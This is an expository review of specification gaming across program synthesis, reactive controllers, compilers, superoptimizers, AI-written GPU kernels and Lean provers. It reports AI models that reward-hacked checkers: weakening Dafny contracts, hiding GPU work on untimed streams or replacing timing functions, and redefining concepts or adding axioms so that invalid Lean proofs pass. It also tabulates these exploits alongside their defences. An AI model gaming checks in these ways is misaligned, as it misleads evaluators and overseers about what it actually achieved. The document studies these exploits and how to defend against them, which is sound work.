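Running up to six copies takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also built a version of LoopInvGen that interleaves the grammars in a single process and never builds the same expression twice. With the richest grammar, PLEARN typically used 5.5 times as much computing time as this version. On problems from a 2018 competition, the new version solved 117 in 429 seconds, while the old one solved 115 in 2,191 seconds. In this setting, most of the harm from a richer grammar could be avoided without giving up the programs that only it can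 express.

### Programming by example

In *programming by example*, the user specifies a program only by giving a few inputs with their outputs. Any program that fits the examples meets the specification, so a verifier cannot reject it, even if it is not the one the user wanted. The best-known system, Sumit Gulwani's FlashFill, completes a spreadsheet column after the user types an entry or two.

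Suppose a column of names starts with "Ada Lovelace" and the user types "Lovelace" beside it. For each of the eight letters, a program could either copy the character at that position in the name or always print that letter. These choices alone give 2^8 = 256 programs that behave differently on other names, including one that prints "Lovelace" for everybody. A program could also describe the position of the text to copy as everything from the fifth character on, the last eight characters, or everything after the first space.

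A second example, "Turing" for "Alan Turing", rules out most of these programs. "Everything after the first space" and "the last word" both still fit. The first correctly returns "von Neumann" for John von Neumann but returns "Ann Evans" for Mary Ann Evans. The second correctly returns "Evans" but shortens "von Neumann" to "Neumann".

Synthesizers usually score programs with a *ranking function* and return the highest-scoring program that fits the examples. According to *Quantitative Programming by Examples* (2019), developers often tune this function heavily to favour the program most likely to do what users expect on new data.

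Ranking doesn't always work. *RobustFill* (2017) used a neural network to write programs for FlashFill's test set, and its failures included programs that fitted the examples but gave wrong outputs on new data. Other systems ask the user for help. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017) describes a tool that splits each row of a server log into fields. A row can be split in a huge number of natural ways, and because it can have up to 50 fields, even one complete example is a lot of work for the user. The tool instead asks questions to narrow down the possibilities. *ValiAssist* (2026) describes two other systems, Wrangler and SUGILITE, that show the user previews or ask for confirmation.

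Since no verifier catches the mistakes here, a richer grammar can give the user a wrong program as well as a longer wait. There is some evidence that this happens. Padhi and colleagues cite work by Inala and Singh, whose example-based system tried small grammars before larger ones and needed significantly fewer examples to find programs that worked on new data.

### Controllers that break their own assumptions

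*Reactive synthesis* builds a controller that must respond to its environment indefinitely. Few goals are achievable in every environment, so engineers write the specification as an implication, A ⇒ G, meaning that if the environment meets assumption A, the controller achieves goal G. An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so a controller can meet the specification by making A false.

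Consider a specification of two lines for a delivery robot:

- Assumption: the corridor is clear again and again.
- Goal: the robot delivers a parcel again and again.

The engineer expects the robot to wait until the corridor is clear, cross it, deliver a parcel and come back for the next one. But the robot can also drive into the corridor and park there forever. The corridor is then never clear again, so the assumption is false, the implication is true, and the robot has met its specification without delivering anything. A verifier would correctly accept both controllers, and nothing in the specification makes the synthesizer more likely to produce the useful one.

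*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) reports that synthesis tools regularly produce controllers that satisfy a specification by making its assumptions false. In one example, a robot in a six-cell maze had to keep visiting two opposite corners, on the assumption that a moving obstacle would keep visiting the other two. The synthesizer slugs produced a controller in which the robot waits for the obstacle to leave its lower corner, then moves into that corner and stays there. The obstacle can never return, which violates the assumption, so the robot never has to visit its own corners again.

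It has also happened with a physical machine. In *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016), a forklift sometimes stopped and did not move again. Two of the specification's assumptions were that the station sensor would not change while the forklift stood still, and that the forklift would eventually leave a station if it moved forward. The controller could apparently make it impossible for both to hold by starting forward and then stopping. The engineers worked this out only after changing the synthesis tool to label each of the controller's transitions with the reason for including it.

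One of the two main kinds of remedy is to check the assumptions. Klein and Pnueli call an environment *well-separated* if the controller can't force it to violate its assumptions, and they devised a test for this. An engineer can then rewrite a specification that fails the test.

The other is to change what counts as a solution. Majumdar and colleagues require that, at every point in a run, the environment can still meet its assumptions. The parked robot fails this requirement because nothing the environment does can clear the corridor, while the robot that crosses and moves on satisfies it. Engineers can't get the same effect by rewriting A and G, because the requirement concerns what could still happen, and A and G describe only what does happen in a single run. The new algorithm's worst-case running time grows with the square of the number of states, as the standard algorithm's does.

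Two earlier approaches are related. In *obliging games*, the controller must leave the environment able to meet its assumptions. It must also achieve its own goal even if the environment doesn't meet them, so fewer problems have a solution. Cooperative synthesis first looks for a controller that makes both A and G true, and uses a weaker requirement if none exists.

These remedies stop the controller from causing the violation, but the environment can still violate an assumption on its own. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) points out that the controller may then do anything. It also warns that engineers may choose assumptions mainly because they make a controller possible, rather than because they are true of the environment.

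Extra computing time does little to create this kind of exploit, because these algorithms already consider every strategy. The controller's abilities matter more, because each new one gives it more ways to falsify an assumption. For example, a robot that can't enter the corridor can't block it. This is consistent with the view that exploitation grows with optimizer strength. But Majumdar and colleagues' change rules out the exploit for a whole class of specifications, so no one has to find the individual loopholes first.

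### Programs that meet weak contracts

Language models now write programs in Lean, and in Dafny and Verus, whose verifiers prove that a program meets its specification. *DafnyCert* (2026) calls a specification *weak* if two programs that verify against it return different outputs for the same valid input. For example, a specification that only requires the result to be at least zero is weak, because a program that returns 0 and one that returns 7 both verify.

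A weak specification can be acceptable. For example, someone who asks for a shortest list from a collection may not care which one they get if there is a tie. But weakness can also be a serious fault, even in carefully verified software. *DafnyCert* cites a tool called IronSpec, which found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems. Each bug allowed an incorrect program to pass.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 contracts and had models write programs and proofs for them, with success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. When the researchers inspected a random sample of the contracts that a model had translated from one language to another, they found a handful that trivial programs could meet, because either the translation had lost a requirement or the human author had left it out. Giving the models a plain-English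 description of the task didn't significantly raise the success rate, which makes sense because a model can pass without knowing what the author wanted.

Training can teach a model to use such gaps. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on tasks from the same benchmark. The model earned the full reward when the Dafny verifier accepted its program, but nothing if a separate check found that it had altered the contract. Its average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

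The thesis then examined the model's outputs on five of those tasks. One contract required only a result of at least zero, and the model returned 0. Another mentioned a helper function that computed the required answer, and the model called it. The thesis counts both as "specification hacking", but the second program returns the right answer, so the shortcut undermines the task as a training exercise without making the output wrong. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the improvement came from exploits.

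As a remedy, the thesis had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark and kept the 1,149 whose contracts seemed faithful and whose solutions weren't trivial. In a new training run on these tasks, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. This drop doesn't measure exploitation either, because the filter had removed easy tasks along with faulty ones.

### Models that write their own contracts

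A model that writes both the contract and the proof can pass more easily by writing a contract that guarantees less, since that is easier to prove. Proofs are also the part models fail most often. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) cites GPT-5.5 scores of 92% for writing code from a description and 14% for proving that given code meets a given contract.

*Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write contracts for existing Dafny programs. When the reward depended only on whether the contract compiled and verified, the verifier accepted more and more contracts, but the share that were at least as strong as a reference contract kept falling. The models had learned to leave out clauses they couldn't prove and to write trivial ones. This is direct evidence that exploitation grows with optimizer strength, because more training against the same checker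 made the accepted contracts weaker.

The researchers then added a reward for contracts that allowed every input the reference allowed and promised at least as much about the output. This stopped the decline, though slightly fewer contracts were accepted. Under the improved reward, larger models (up to 14 billion parameters) got more contracts accepted and also wrote stronger ones. However, someone has to supply reference contracts for the training programs.

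A simpler safeguard is to give no reward for empty contracts. *SpecRL* (2026) does this when the postcondition is always true or the precondition is always false, because an empty contract that verifies can otherwise score higher than a meaningful one that doesn't. This rule doesn't address contracts that are too weak but not empty.

A model can also omit contracts without trying to exploit the verifier. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for HumanEval with a prompt from an earlier study. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of those had any postcondition. The example in the prompt had none, and the model probably copied its format. Still, 92.6% of all attempts passed HumanEval's original tests. Verification therefore established very little, but there was no sign that the model was exploiting anything.

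Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that rejects a program unless its postcondition refers to a separately written specification. On two sets of programming problems in Rust, 11% and 15% of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests, though errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust may have caused some of these failures.

The second set came from *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark that includes wrong outputs that a good postcondition should reject. Of the 1,316 verified programs that passed its hidden tests, only 41% also had contracts that passed the benchmark's checks. A contract can therefore be inadequate even when the program is fine, which matters when someone later changes the program and relies on the contract to catch mistakes.

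*VerusEval* gives the example of a program that returns a shortest list from a collection. Its contract requires the output to have the right length but not to be in the collection. For a collection that contains [1, 2] and [3], the contract would also allow [9].

*VerusEval* is also one of the few studies that compare models. Five models wrote contracts for the same 762 tasks using the same workflow. The table shows how many contracts the verifier accepted, and what share of those passed checks against example inputs and outputs and were also provably equivalent to the reference contract.

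| Model | Contracts accepted | Share of accepted contracts that passed both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 487 | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 558 | 43% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 590 | 46% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 610 | 45% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 672 | 41% |

DeepSeek-Reasoner, the stronger model, had 185 more contracts accepted than Llama 4 Maverick, but only about 45 more that passed both checks. This is weak evidence that a larger share of its accepted contracts were wrong, because the additional contracts may belong to harder tasks, and a missing proof of equivalence doesn't make a contract wrong. On tasks for which both models had scores, *VerusEval* found no clear difference in how often their contracts matched the reference.

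## Do compilers and superoptimizers exploit more as they optimize harder?

A *compiler* translates source code into machine instructions and tries to make them fast. What those instructions must do is determined by the program and by the standard that defines what programs in the language mean. The C standard leaves some operations undefined, such as reading through a null pointer (one that points to nothing) or adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store. If a program does one of these things, the standard permits any behaviour. *Undefined Behavior in C and C++* (2026) describes undefined behaviour as essentially whatever nobody has specified as a requirement.

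Compilers use this freedom by assuming that programs never do anything undefined. Suppose a programmer wants a program to stop if x + 100 would overflow, and tests for this with "x + 100 < x". On ordinary hardware, adding 100 to a 32-bit x of 2,147,483,600 wraps around to −2,147,483,596, so the test works. But the standard leaves this overflow undefined, so the compiler may assume that x + 100 is always larger than x and delete the test.

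Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems*, describe a more serious case in the Linux kernel. The code read a field through a pointer called tun and only afterwards checked whether tun was null. The compiler gcc removed the check by the following steps:

1. The program reads through tun.
2. Reading through a null pointer is undefined, so the compiler may assume that tun is not null.
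3. The later check can then never succeed, so the compiler deletes it.

The original mistake would normally only crash the process when tun was null. If an attacker had made address zero readable, the check would have caught the null pointer. Without the check, the attacker could gain elevated privileges.

According to Wang and colleagues, a compiler may replace one program with another if, for every input, either both give the same result or the original has undefined behavior. This has the same form as the delivery robot's specification, which the robot could meet by making an assumption false. Unlike the robot, the compiler doesn't break the assumption itself, because the programmer has already broken it.

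It is debatable whether these deletions are exploits. The standard allows them, and compiler developers have told programmers to fix their broken code. But the programmer wrote the check and wanted it to run. The deletions are unintended solutions if the programmer counts as the specification's author, but correct if the standards committee does.

### Newer compilers discard more checks

Wang and colleagues tried six such checks on 16 versions of 12 compilers and recorded the lowest optimization level at which each version discarded each check. Levels run from -O0, which is meant to do little or no optimization, to -O3, and -O2 is the usual choice for released software. The table shows the two compilers for which they tested several versions. A dash means the compiler kept the check at every level.

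| Version | Pointer overflow: p + 100 < p | Null check after use | x + 100 < x | x + 100 < 0, for positive x | Oversized shift: 1 << x is 0 | abs(x) < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gcc 2.95.3 (2001) | – | – | -O1 | – | – | – |
| gcc 3.4.6 (2006) | – | -O2 | -O1 | – | – | – |
| gcc 4.2.1 (2007) | -O0 | – | -O2 | – | – | -O2 |
| gcc 4.8.1 (2013) | -O2 | -O2 | -O2 | -O2 | – | -O2 |
| clang 1.0 (2009) | -O1 | – | – | – | – | – |
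| clang 3.3 (2013) | -O1 | – | -O1 | – | -O1 | – |

At -O2, gcc went from discarding one check in 2001 to five in 2013, and clang went from one to three in four years. Better analysis explains at least part of this increase. Version 4 of gcc began tracking the range of values a variable can take, which helps it discard a check like the fourth one. A compiler can discard the last check only if its analysis covers what the library function abs does.

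This is good evidence that exploitation grows with optimizer strength, because the relevant parts of the standard barely changed while the compilers improved. Someone who wrote all six checks in 2001 and never changed the code would have lost four more of them by 2013 just by upgrading gcc.

The totals make the trend look more consistent than it is, though. Gcc 4.2.1 kept the null check that 3.4.6 had discarded. At -O1, the first three gcc versions each discarded one check and the fourth discarded none, because the developers had moved some optimizations to a higher level. So what gets discarded depends on the developers' choices as well as on the compiler's power. Six checks are also a small sample, and people are more likely to collect examples that recent compilers break. The table also doesn't show what share of real programs went wrong.

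The other ten compilers each discarded between one and three checks. Across all 16 versions, four of the deletions happened even at -O0, so turning optimization off doesn't reliably prevent them.

### Finding and closing the gaps

Wang and colleagues also built STACK, a tool that warns programmers about code of this kind. It runs an optimizer on a program twice, first without and then with the assumption that the program never does anything undefined. STACK reports any code that only the second run removes or simplifies. Developers of Linux, Postgres, Python and other software confirmed and fixed 160 bugs that it found. It also flagged code in 3,471 of the 8,575 Debian packages that contained C or C++, although some of those warnings will have been about checks that didn't matter.

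STACK made 68 reports about the database Postgres:

- 9 were bugs that the developers fixed promptly after seeing how to crash the server with them.
- 29 were checks that Intel's or PathScale's compiler already discarded.
- 26 were *time bombs*, checks that none of the tested compilers discarded but STACK's optimizer could.
- 4 were redundant code that needed no fix.

If the growth view is right, stronger compilers should remove the checks described as time bombs. A direct test would be to compile the same 26 checks with today's compilers and count how many remain.

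A fix to Postgres introduced one of the time bombs. Dividing −2^63 by −1 overflows, and Postgres checked for this only after doing the division, so a malicious query could crash the server. Wang and colleagues proposed checking for those two numbers before dividing. The Postgres developers preferred to detect −2^63 by testing whether negating the number left its sign unchanged. But negating −2^63 also overflows, so a compiler may delete that test too. In another program, gcc had already optimized a similar test, which made the program print minus signs in an infinite loop.

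Finding these bugs took little effort. STACK analysed the Linux kernel in 62 minutes, about twice as long as the kernel took to build. The developers of Kerberos, a login system, fixed all 11 bugs reported to them, and STACK then found no more. But it caught only seven of ten known examples from real systems. According to slides from the University of Washington, companies adopted STACK and it influenced the C++ standards committee.

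Programmers can also use compiler options to define the behavior of some undefined operations across a whole program. The gcc option -fwrapv makes signed addition, subtraction and multiplication wrap around, and -fno-delete-null-pointer-checks preserves checks like the one on tun. In 2013 there were no such options for shifts or division, and other compilers might not support these options or might interpret them differently. *Sanitizers* insert run-time checks that report undefined operations. They catch a problem only when the program runs on an input that triggers it, and programmers write overflow checks for inputs that rarely come up.

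The options make programs slower, but perhaps not by much. *Undefined Behavior in C and C++* cites earlier research that found only small gains from optimizations that rely on undefined behaviour. If so, compiler developers could give up most of this exploitation with little loss of speed. Wang and colleagues point out that the standard would also let a compiler implement "x + 100 < x" as the programmer intended, as a fast overflow test using a flag that many processors set after an addition.

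### Superoptimizers

An ordinary compiler applies a fixed set of improvements. A *superoptimizer* searches for the fastest or shortest sequence of instructions that does the same job as a given program. Massalin introduced the idea in 1987 with a tool that ran instruction sequences on test inputs, starting with the shortest. The number of sequences grows exponentially with length, so the method works only for very short programs.

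Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, replaced exhaustive search with random search. Their tool, STOKE, makes random changes to a program and scores each version, or *rewrite*. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) gives the score as

cost = ωₑ × eq + ωₚ × perf

Here eq measures how far the rewrite's results differ from the original's, perf estimates its running time, and the two ω's are weights. STOKE always accepts a change that lowers the cost and sometimes accepts one that raises it, which helps the search escape local minima.

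Under the formula alone, a wrong program can get a better (lower) score than a correct one. If both weights are 1, a correct rewrite with a running time of 10 scores 10, while one that gets two bits wrong and has a running time of 3 scores 5. Passing through wrong programs helps the search, but the final result must be correct. Even eq = 0 means only that the rewrite matched the original on the tests. If a rewrite of a function with one 32-bit input is wrong for a single value, a random test has about a one in four billion chance of finding the error. STOKE therefore follows the search with a formal check that the rewrite and the original are equivalent on every input.

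STOKE's programs matched or beat those from gcc at full optimization, and sometimes beat expert handwritten code. But STOKE has fewer opportunities than gcc to delete an overflow check, because it starts from machine code that LLVM produced at -O0. Neither version of clang, which is built on LLVM, discarded any of the six checks at that level. An addition that overflows has a definite result in this machine code, so a rewrite without the check would behave differently for a large x and fail the equivalence check. A very strong search therefore exploits less than a weaker one when its specification leaves less undefined.

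This protection covers only what the equivalence check can handle. STOKE was originally limited to code without loops, since proving two loops equivalent generally requires an invariant. When the same researchers extended it to floating-point arithmetic in 2014, they allowed small differences from the original output to make the code faster. They could not formally verify most of those rewrites, so they used a second random search to find inputs with large errors. This gives strong evidence, but not proof, that a rewrite is acceptable.

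### AI-written GPU kernels

A *GPU kernel* is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, and is unrelated to the Lean or Linux kernels. The benchmark KernelBench has 250 tasks, each with a reference program written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. A language model must write a faster program with the same output. The checker runs both programs on random inputs, checks that their outputs match within a tolerance, and times them. The task is much like superoptimization, but without a proof that the two programs are equivalent.

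In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to evolve GPU kernels, and claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch. Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they used a memory exploit to avoid the correctness check. Sakana then acknowledged the exploit in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) and made its evaluation code more robust.

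*Kevin* (2025), which trained a model on KernelBench, describes a fault in the checker that allows incomplete kernels to pass. The checker ran the reference program first, and the new kernel then received the same block of memory for its output. If the kernel computed only part of the answer, the rest of the block still held the reference program's correct results. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports that some kernels passed while doing nothing.

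Sakana later released a stricter benchmark. Its paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), gives examples of kernels that pass KernelBench with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. The original archive of about 30,000 kernels remained in use, so others had to filter it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its results with the archive on 59 tasks. For each task, it reviewed the fastest supposedly correct kernel and moved to the next fastest if that one exploited the benchmark.

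In a second case, *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model against the checker, using reinforcement learning to reward faster kernels. It first reported an average speed-up of 17.7 times and a maximum of 449 times. A GPU can run several queues of work, called *streams*, at once, but KernelBench timed only the main one. Of the model's 250 kernels, 82 moved work to other streams, so the timer stopped before they had finished. If the other 168 had an average speed-up of about 3 times, those 82 must have averaged nearly 50 times.

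Outsiders again found much of the problem. On the Hugging Face page for *CUDA-L1*, one reported speed-ups below 1.5 times on five random tasks after correcting the benchmark. GitHub users found kernels that delayed their calculation until the checker compared the outputs, after timing had ended. Within about two weeks of first posting the paper, Li and colleagues revised the average speed-up to 3.12 times, with a median of 1.42. They also added a model to inspect any kernel whose reward jumped, and gave it a database of past exploits. In their experience, nobody can anticipate these exploits before training.

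### Stricter benchmarks

NVIDIA's *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 kernels as exploits, or 14.5% of all submissions by its optimizing agents. The most common exploit, found in 259 cases, was calculating at lower precision than the task required. Another 134 kernels replaced the timing functions. The table lists the main exploits in these studies and the defences against them.

| Exploit | Defence |
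|---|---|
| Move work to a stream that the timer ignores | Wait for all streams, or forbid extra ones |
| Delay the calculation until after timing | Require an ordinary, fully computed output |
| Save a result and return it when an input has the same memory address | Copy the inputs and shift their addresses on every run |
| Replace the timing functions | Check before and after that they are still the originals |
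| Calculate at lower precision | Allow smaller numerical errors |

Some of these defences also restrict legitimate programs. For example, *SOL-ExecBench* forbids all extra streams, although they can have valid uses. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) instead runs each kernel inside the software that would use it, and measures the whole system's speed and accuracy from separate processes that the kernel can't access.

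Other exploits produce the right output but don't do the task. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes code that calls PyTorch's own operation and then uses a custom kernel to copy the result. The paper checks for such tricks by analysing which code can run and by having a language model judge the code.

Physical limits provide another simple check. According to the Stanford lab, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations at the precision it considers. An H100 processor can do at most about 990 trillion a second, so any reported time under 0.138 milliseconds must come from cheating or a timing error. The check misses false speed-ups that stay within the limit. The lab also warns that new exploits keep emerging after it patches known ones, and are often harder to detect. It recommends carefully inspecting any high-scoring output, and *SOL-ExecBench*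 has people review any kernel proposed as a new baseline.

In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) caught a subtler exploit in a kernel GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The test inputs were all between 0 and 1, so returning them unchanged gave the right answer, apparently 374 times as fast as PyTorch. The kernel did this only if the input had exactly the test's dimensions, 4,096 by 393,216, and otherwise calculated ReLU properly. Tests with inputs of other sizes would therefore have missed the exploit, but reversing the sign of the inputs exposed it.

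Zhang and colleagues tested kernels from seven models on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. On 35 of the 250 tasks, at least one kernel passed the original test but failed a new one. Some of these failures were ordinary numerical errors. For example, one of GPT-5.5's kernels calculated a variance in one pass as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. This is faster but can lose most of the accuracy because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. The kernel's error was negligible on the original inputs but 0.236 on inputs three times as large.

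GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times under the stricter evaluation, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Most of the drop came from letting PyTorch use a faster arithmetic mode that modern GPUs support, and exploits account for only a small part. On tasks that combine several operations, the faster mode alone reduced the speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88, and the new inputs then reduced it only slightly, to 0.85.

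Two language models then reviewed the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. Both flagged the same six as suspicious, and human reviewers confirmed that four of them, or 0.9% of the 453, were exploits. The true rate could be higher, because people checked only those six. It also can't be compared directly with the 33% of CUDA-L1's kernels that hid work on extra streams or the 14.5% that *SOL-ExecBench* rejected, because those figures include kernels that the checks later removed. Still, the low rate suggests that better automated checks can stop most known exploits, as the cheap-review view predicts.

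Three other tasks have reference programs that always return zero, so no choice of inputs would have exposed the problem. One replaces every positive number with zero and then every negative number with zero. A kernel that skips the calculation and returns zeros is correct on every input and appears 30 to 200 times as fast. It would be a valid result for a superoptimizer, and an equivalence check would correctly approve it. Zhang and colleagues removed the three tasks.

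## How have AI provers got invalid proofs accepted?

The Lean kernel checks every step of a proof, so it leaves a search much less room for exploits than a test suite does. But the kernel is only one part of the software that decides whether an AI prover has succeeded, and most of the accepted invalid proofs relied on gaps in the other parts. A proof is invalid here if it doesn't establish the requested formal theorem.

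### The parts of a Lean checker

A submitted file passes through four stages:

1. The *front end* translates the file into a proof term, which spells out every logical step. The file can contain *tactics*, which search for pieces of the proof, and *metaprograms*, which run during the translation and can even change Lean's syntax.
2. The kernel checks the term. If every step follows the rules, it adds the theorem to the *environment*, the collection of definitions and theorems accepted so far.
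3. Lean can then list the axioms (unproved assumptions) that the theorem depends on. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones. If the author skipped a step with the placeholder "sorry", that shows up as an extra axiom.
4. A script outside the kernel decides whether the file proves the requested theorem using only permitted axioms.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) calls the kernel the *trust boundary*. The kernel guarantees that a term proves a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended or that the script passed the right statement to the kernel.

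### LongCat-Flash-Prover

The Chinese company Meituan released LongCat-Flash-Prover, a model with 560 billion parameters, in March 2026. Meituan used reinforcement learning to train it to write Lean proofs, rewarding those that passed an existing open-source pipeline. The pipeline compiled each file and compared the target theorem with the requested one, but let the model edit everything around the theorem. Such edits can be legitimate, because long proofs often need their own definitions and intermediate results.

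When the pass rate on training problems shot up around step 80, the developers investigated and found that the model was cheating. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* lists nine patterns, which fall into four kinds:

- changing what the theorem means, by redefining a concept, operation or constant that it mentions
- adding a false assumption, as an axiom or as a hidden premise
- replacing the theorem with a trivial one of the same name, or making Lean stop reading before it reaches the theorem
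- altering Lean's syntax or switching off its safety checks

The paper illustrates these with a problem from the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. A set contains at least one positive whole number, and whenever it contains n, it also contains every positive divisor of 2025^n − 15^n. The task is to prove that the set contains all positive whole numbers. If the file first redefines "divides" so that every number divides every other, the proof takes a few lines. A script that compares the theorem's text detects no change, because only the definition is different. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because the theorem is true under the new definition and the proof establishes it.

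The developers wrote a lightweight parser that converts the problem and the submitted proof into syntax trees, compares them and rejects any file that uses one of these tricks. They added this check to the reward and resumed training from step 80. They then had a model from each version of the run write proofs for 1,024 training problems.

| Proofs that pass | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
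|---|---|---|
| Lean's compiler | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| and the comparison of the target theorem | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| and the new parser | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The first model looks far better than the second under the old checks but ranks below it under the parser. The parser rejected 71% of the first model's proofs that had passed the old checks, compared with 29% of the second's.

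This run supports the view that exploitation grows with optimizer strength, because the pipeline stayed the same while training against it continued, and the model found gaps that had apparently caused no alarm before. It also fits the earlier point that faults shared by many tasks are the most dangerous, since a trick that works on the Putnam problem works on almost any other problem.

The same run also fits the view that review takes little effort. The developers noticed the problem on an ordinary graph of the pass rate, a small program caught the cheating, and the model trained with the repaired reward produced 74% more proofs that passed every check.

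The new reward had not eliminated the exploit after 16 steps, since the second model still wrote 203 proofs that passed the old checks but failed the parser. Sixteen steps are also too few to show whether a model trained for longer would have found a gap in the parser. The last row relies on the parser alone to determine validity, so the 499 would include any invalid proofs that it accepted. The parser may also have rejected some sound proofs that used a forbidden command.

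The exploit was easy to notice because it worked on almost every problem. An exploit that worked on only one problem in a hundred would have raised the pass rate by at most one percentage point, and nobody would have investigated such a small increase.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2

Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs claimed by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a Lean prover from 2025, relied on a rarer fault, a bug in Lean's front end. One was for a problem in miniF2F, and two, by the 7-billion-parameter version, were for problems in PutnamBench. Both benchmarks consist largely of competition problems.

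The bug involved a tactic that searches Lean's library for a theorem matching the current goal. Lean had inserted a "sorry", its placeholder for a missing step, which normally triggers a warning. A second error, in the levels that Lean assigns to types to avoid paradoxes, suppressed the warning. Lean then reported success even though the front end had never sent the kernel a complete proof to check, so the kernel itself made no mistake.

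Lean's developers fixed the bug, and versions 4.20.0 and later don't have it. But *LongCat-Flash-Prover* still reports using a Lean 4.15 server.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained with reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward", but three proofs are weak evidence for a claim about any loophole. LongCat-Flash-Prover is a better example, though its exploits were much easier to find by chance than an interaction between two errors.

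Lean's compiler is another weak point outside the kernel. One tactic hands a calculation to the compiler and adds the result as an axiom, so anyone who permits that axiom trusts the whole compiler. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that known compiler bugs have led to proofs of False, and they recommend that evaluators forbid or restrict the tactic.

### Kernel bugs in 2026

Lean's kernel had bugs too, and people used AI to find several of them in the summer of 2026. The bug Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol did little to help an attacker. According to The Lean Language Reference, exploiting it required running a malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

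The bug behind Kumar's Collatz "disproof" was more serious. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it concerned data types that take parameters, as "list of numbers" does. In some nested types, the kernel didn't check what the proof had supplied for a parameter that the type's definition never used. The front end does check this, but a metaprogram can bypass it by sending a type straight to the kernel.

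Kumar published the disproof on 25 July. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. According to The Lean Language Reference, the developers fixed it in an hour and released the fix the same day. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found more programming mistakes. The developers had fixed all of those by 1 August.

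Some suggested restricting metaprograms, since all these bugs could be reached only through them. De Moura rejects this because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter memory. The kernel therefore has to reject a bad declaration by itself, wherever it came from.

Lawrence Paulson, who developed the rival proof assistant Isabelle, argues instead in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's kernel does too much. In the older design he prefers, the programming language allows only a small set of inference rules to create theorems, and proofs need not be stored for a second program to check. He also knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error missed by a proof assistant's own kernel, and nanoda had accepted the Collatz "disproof" too.

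Selsam's results, which de Moura published two days later, weaken the second argument because nanoda caught all of those bugs. The copy of nanoda that accepted the "disproof" was a week old and had an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed. But Paulson's complaint about complexity still has force, since the Collatz bug was in one of the more intricate parts of the kernel. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug because its developers had ported that part from the official kernel, and a second checker helps much less if it copies the first.

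Kumar believes it was a coincidence that the proof exploited both bugs at about the time they became known, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. If it had, publishing that report briefly made the search stronger, at least against people who hadn't upgraded.

Strong models also found faults outside the kernel. Trail of Bits found the fault behind its nonsense proof of Fermat's Last Theorem while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review method. The fault was in a function that extracts part of a string, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

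In all these cases, somebody had a model examine Lean's software or used it to build a false proof. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, describes the discoveries as a short spike. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports having seen no AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. The DeepSeek proofs did rely on such a bug, but nothing suggests that the model was looking for one. The kernel bugs are therefore good evidence of what a strong search can find, but weak evidence of what provers do when asked for ordinary proofs.

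### Comparator and independent checkers

Comparator, the strict judge for Lean proofs, takes two files. The *challenge* is the theorem statement, written by someone trustworthy, and the *solution* comes from the prover. A copy of the tool's instructions on Ecosyste.ms describes the process, which amounts to four steps:

1. Build each file in a sandbox and export the resulting definitions and proofs.
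2. Check that every definition used in the theorem statement is the same in both exports.
3. Check that the proof uses only axioms on a permitted list.
4. Replay the solution through the kernel.

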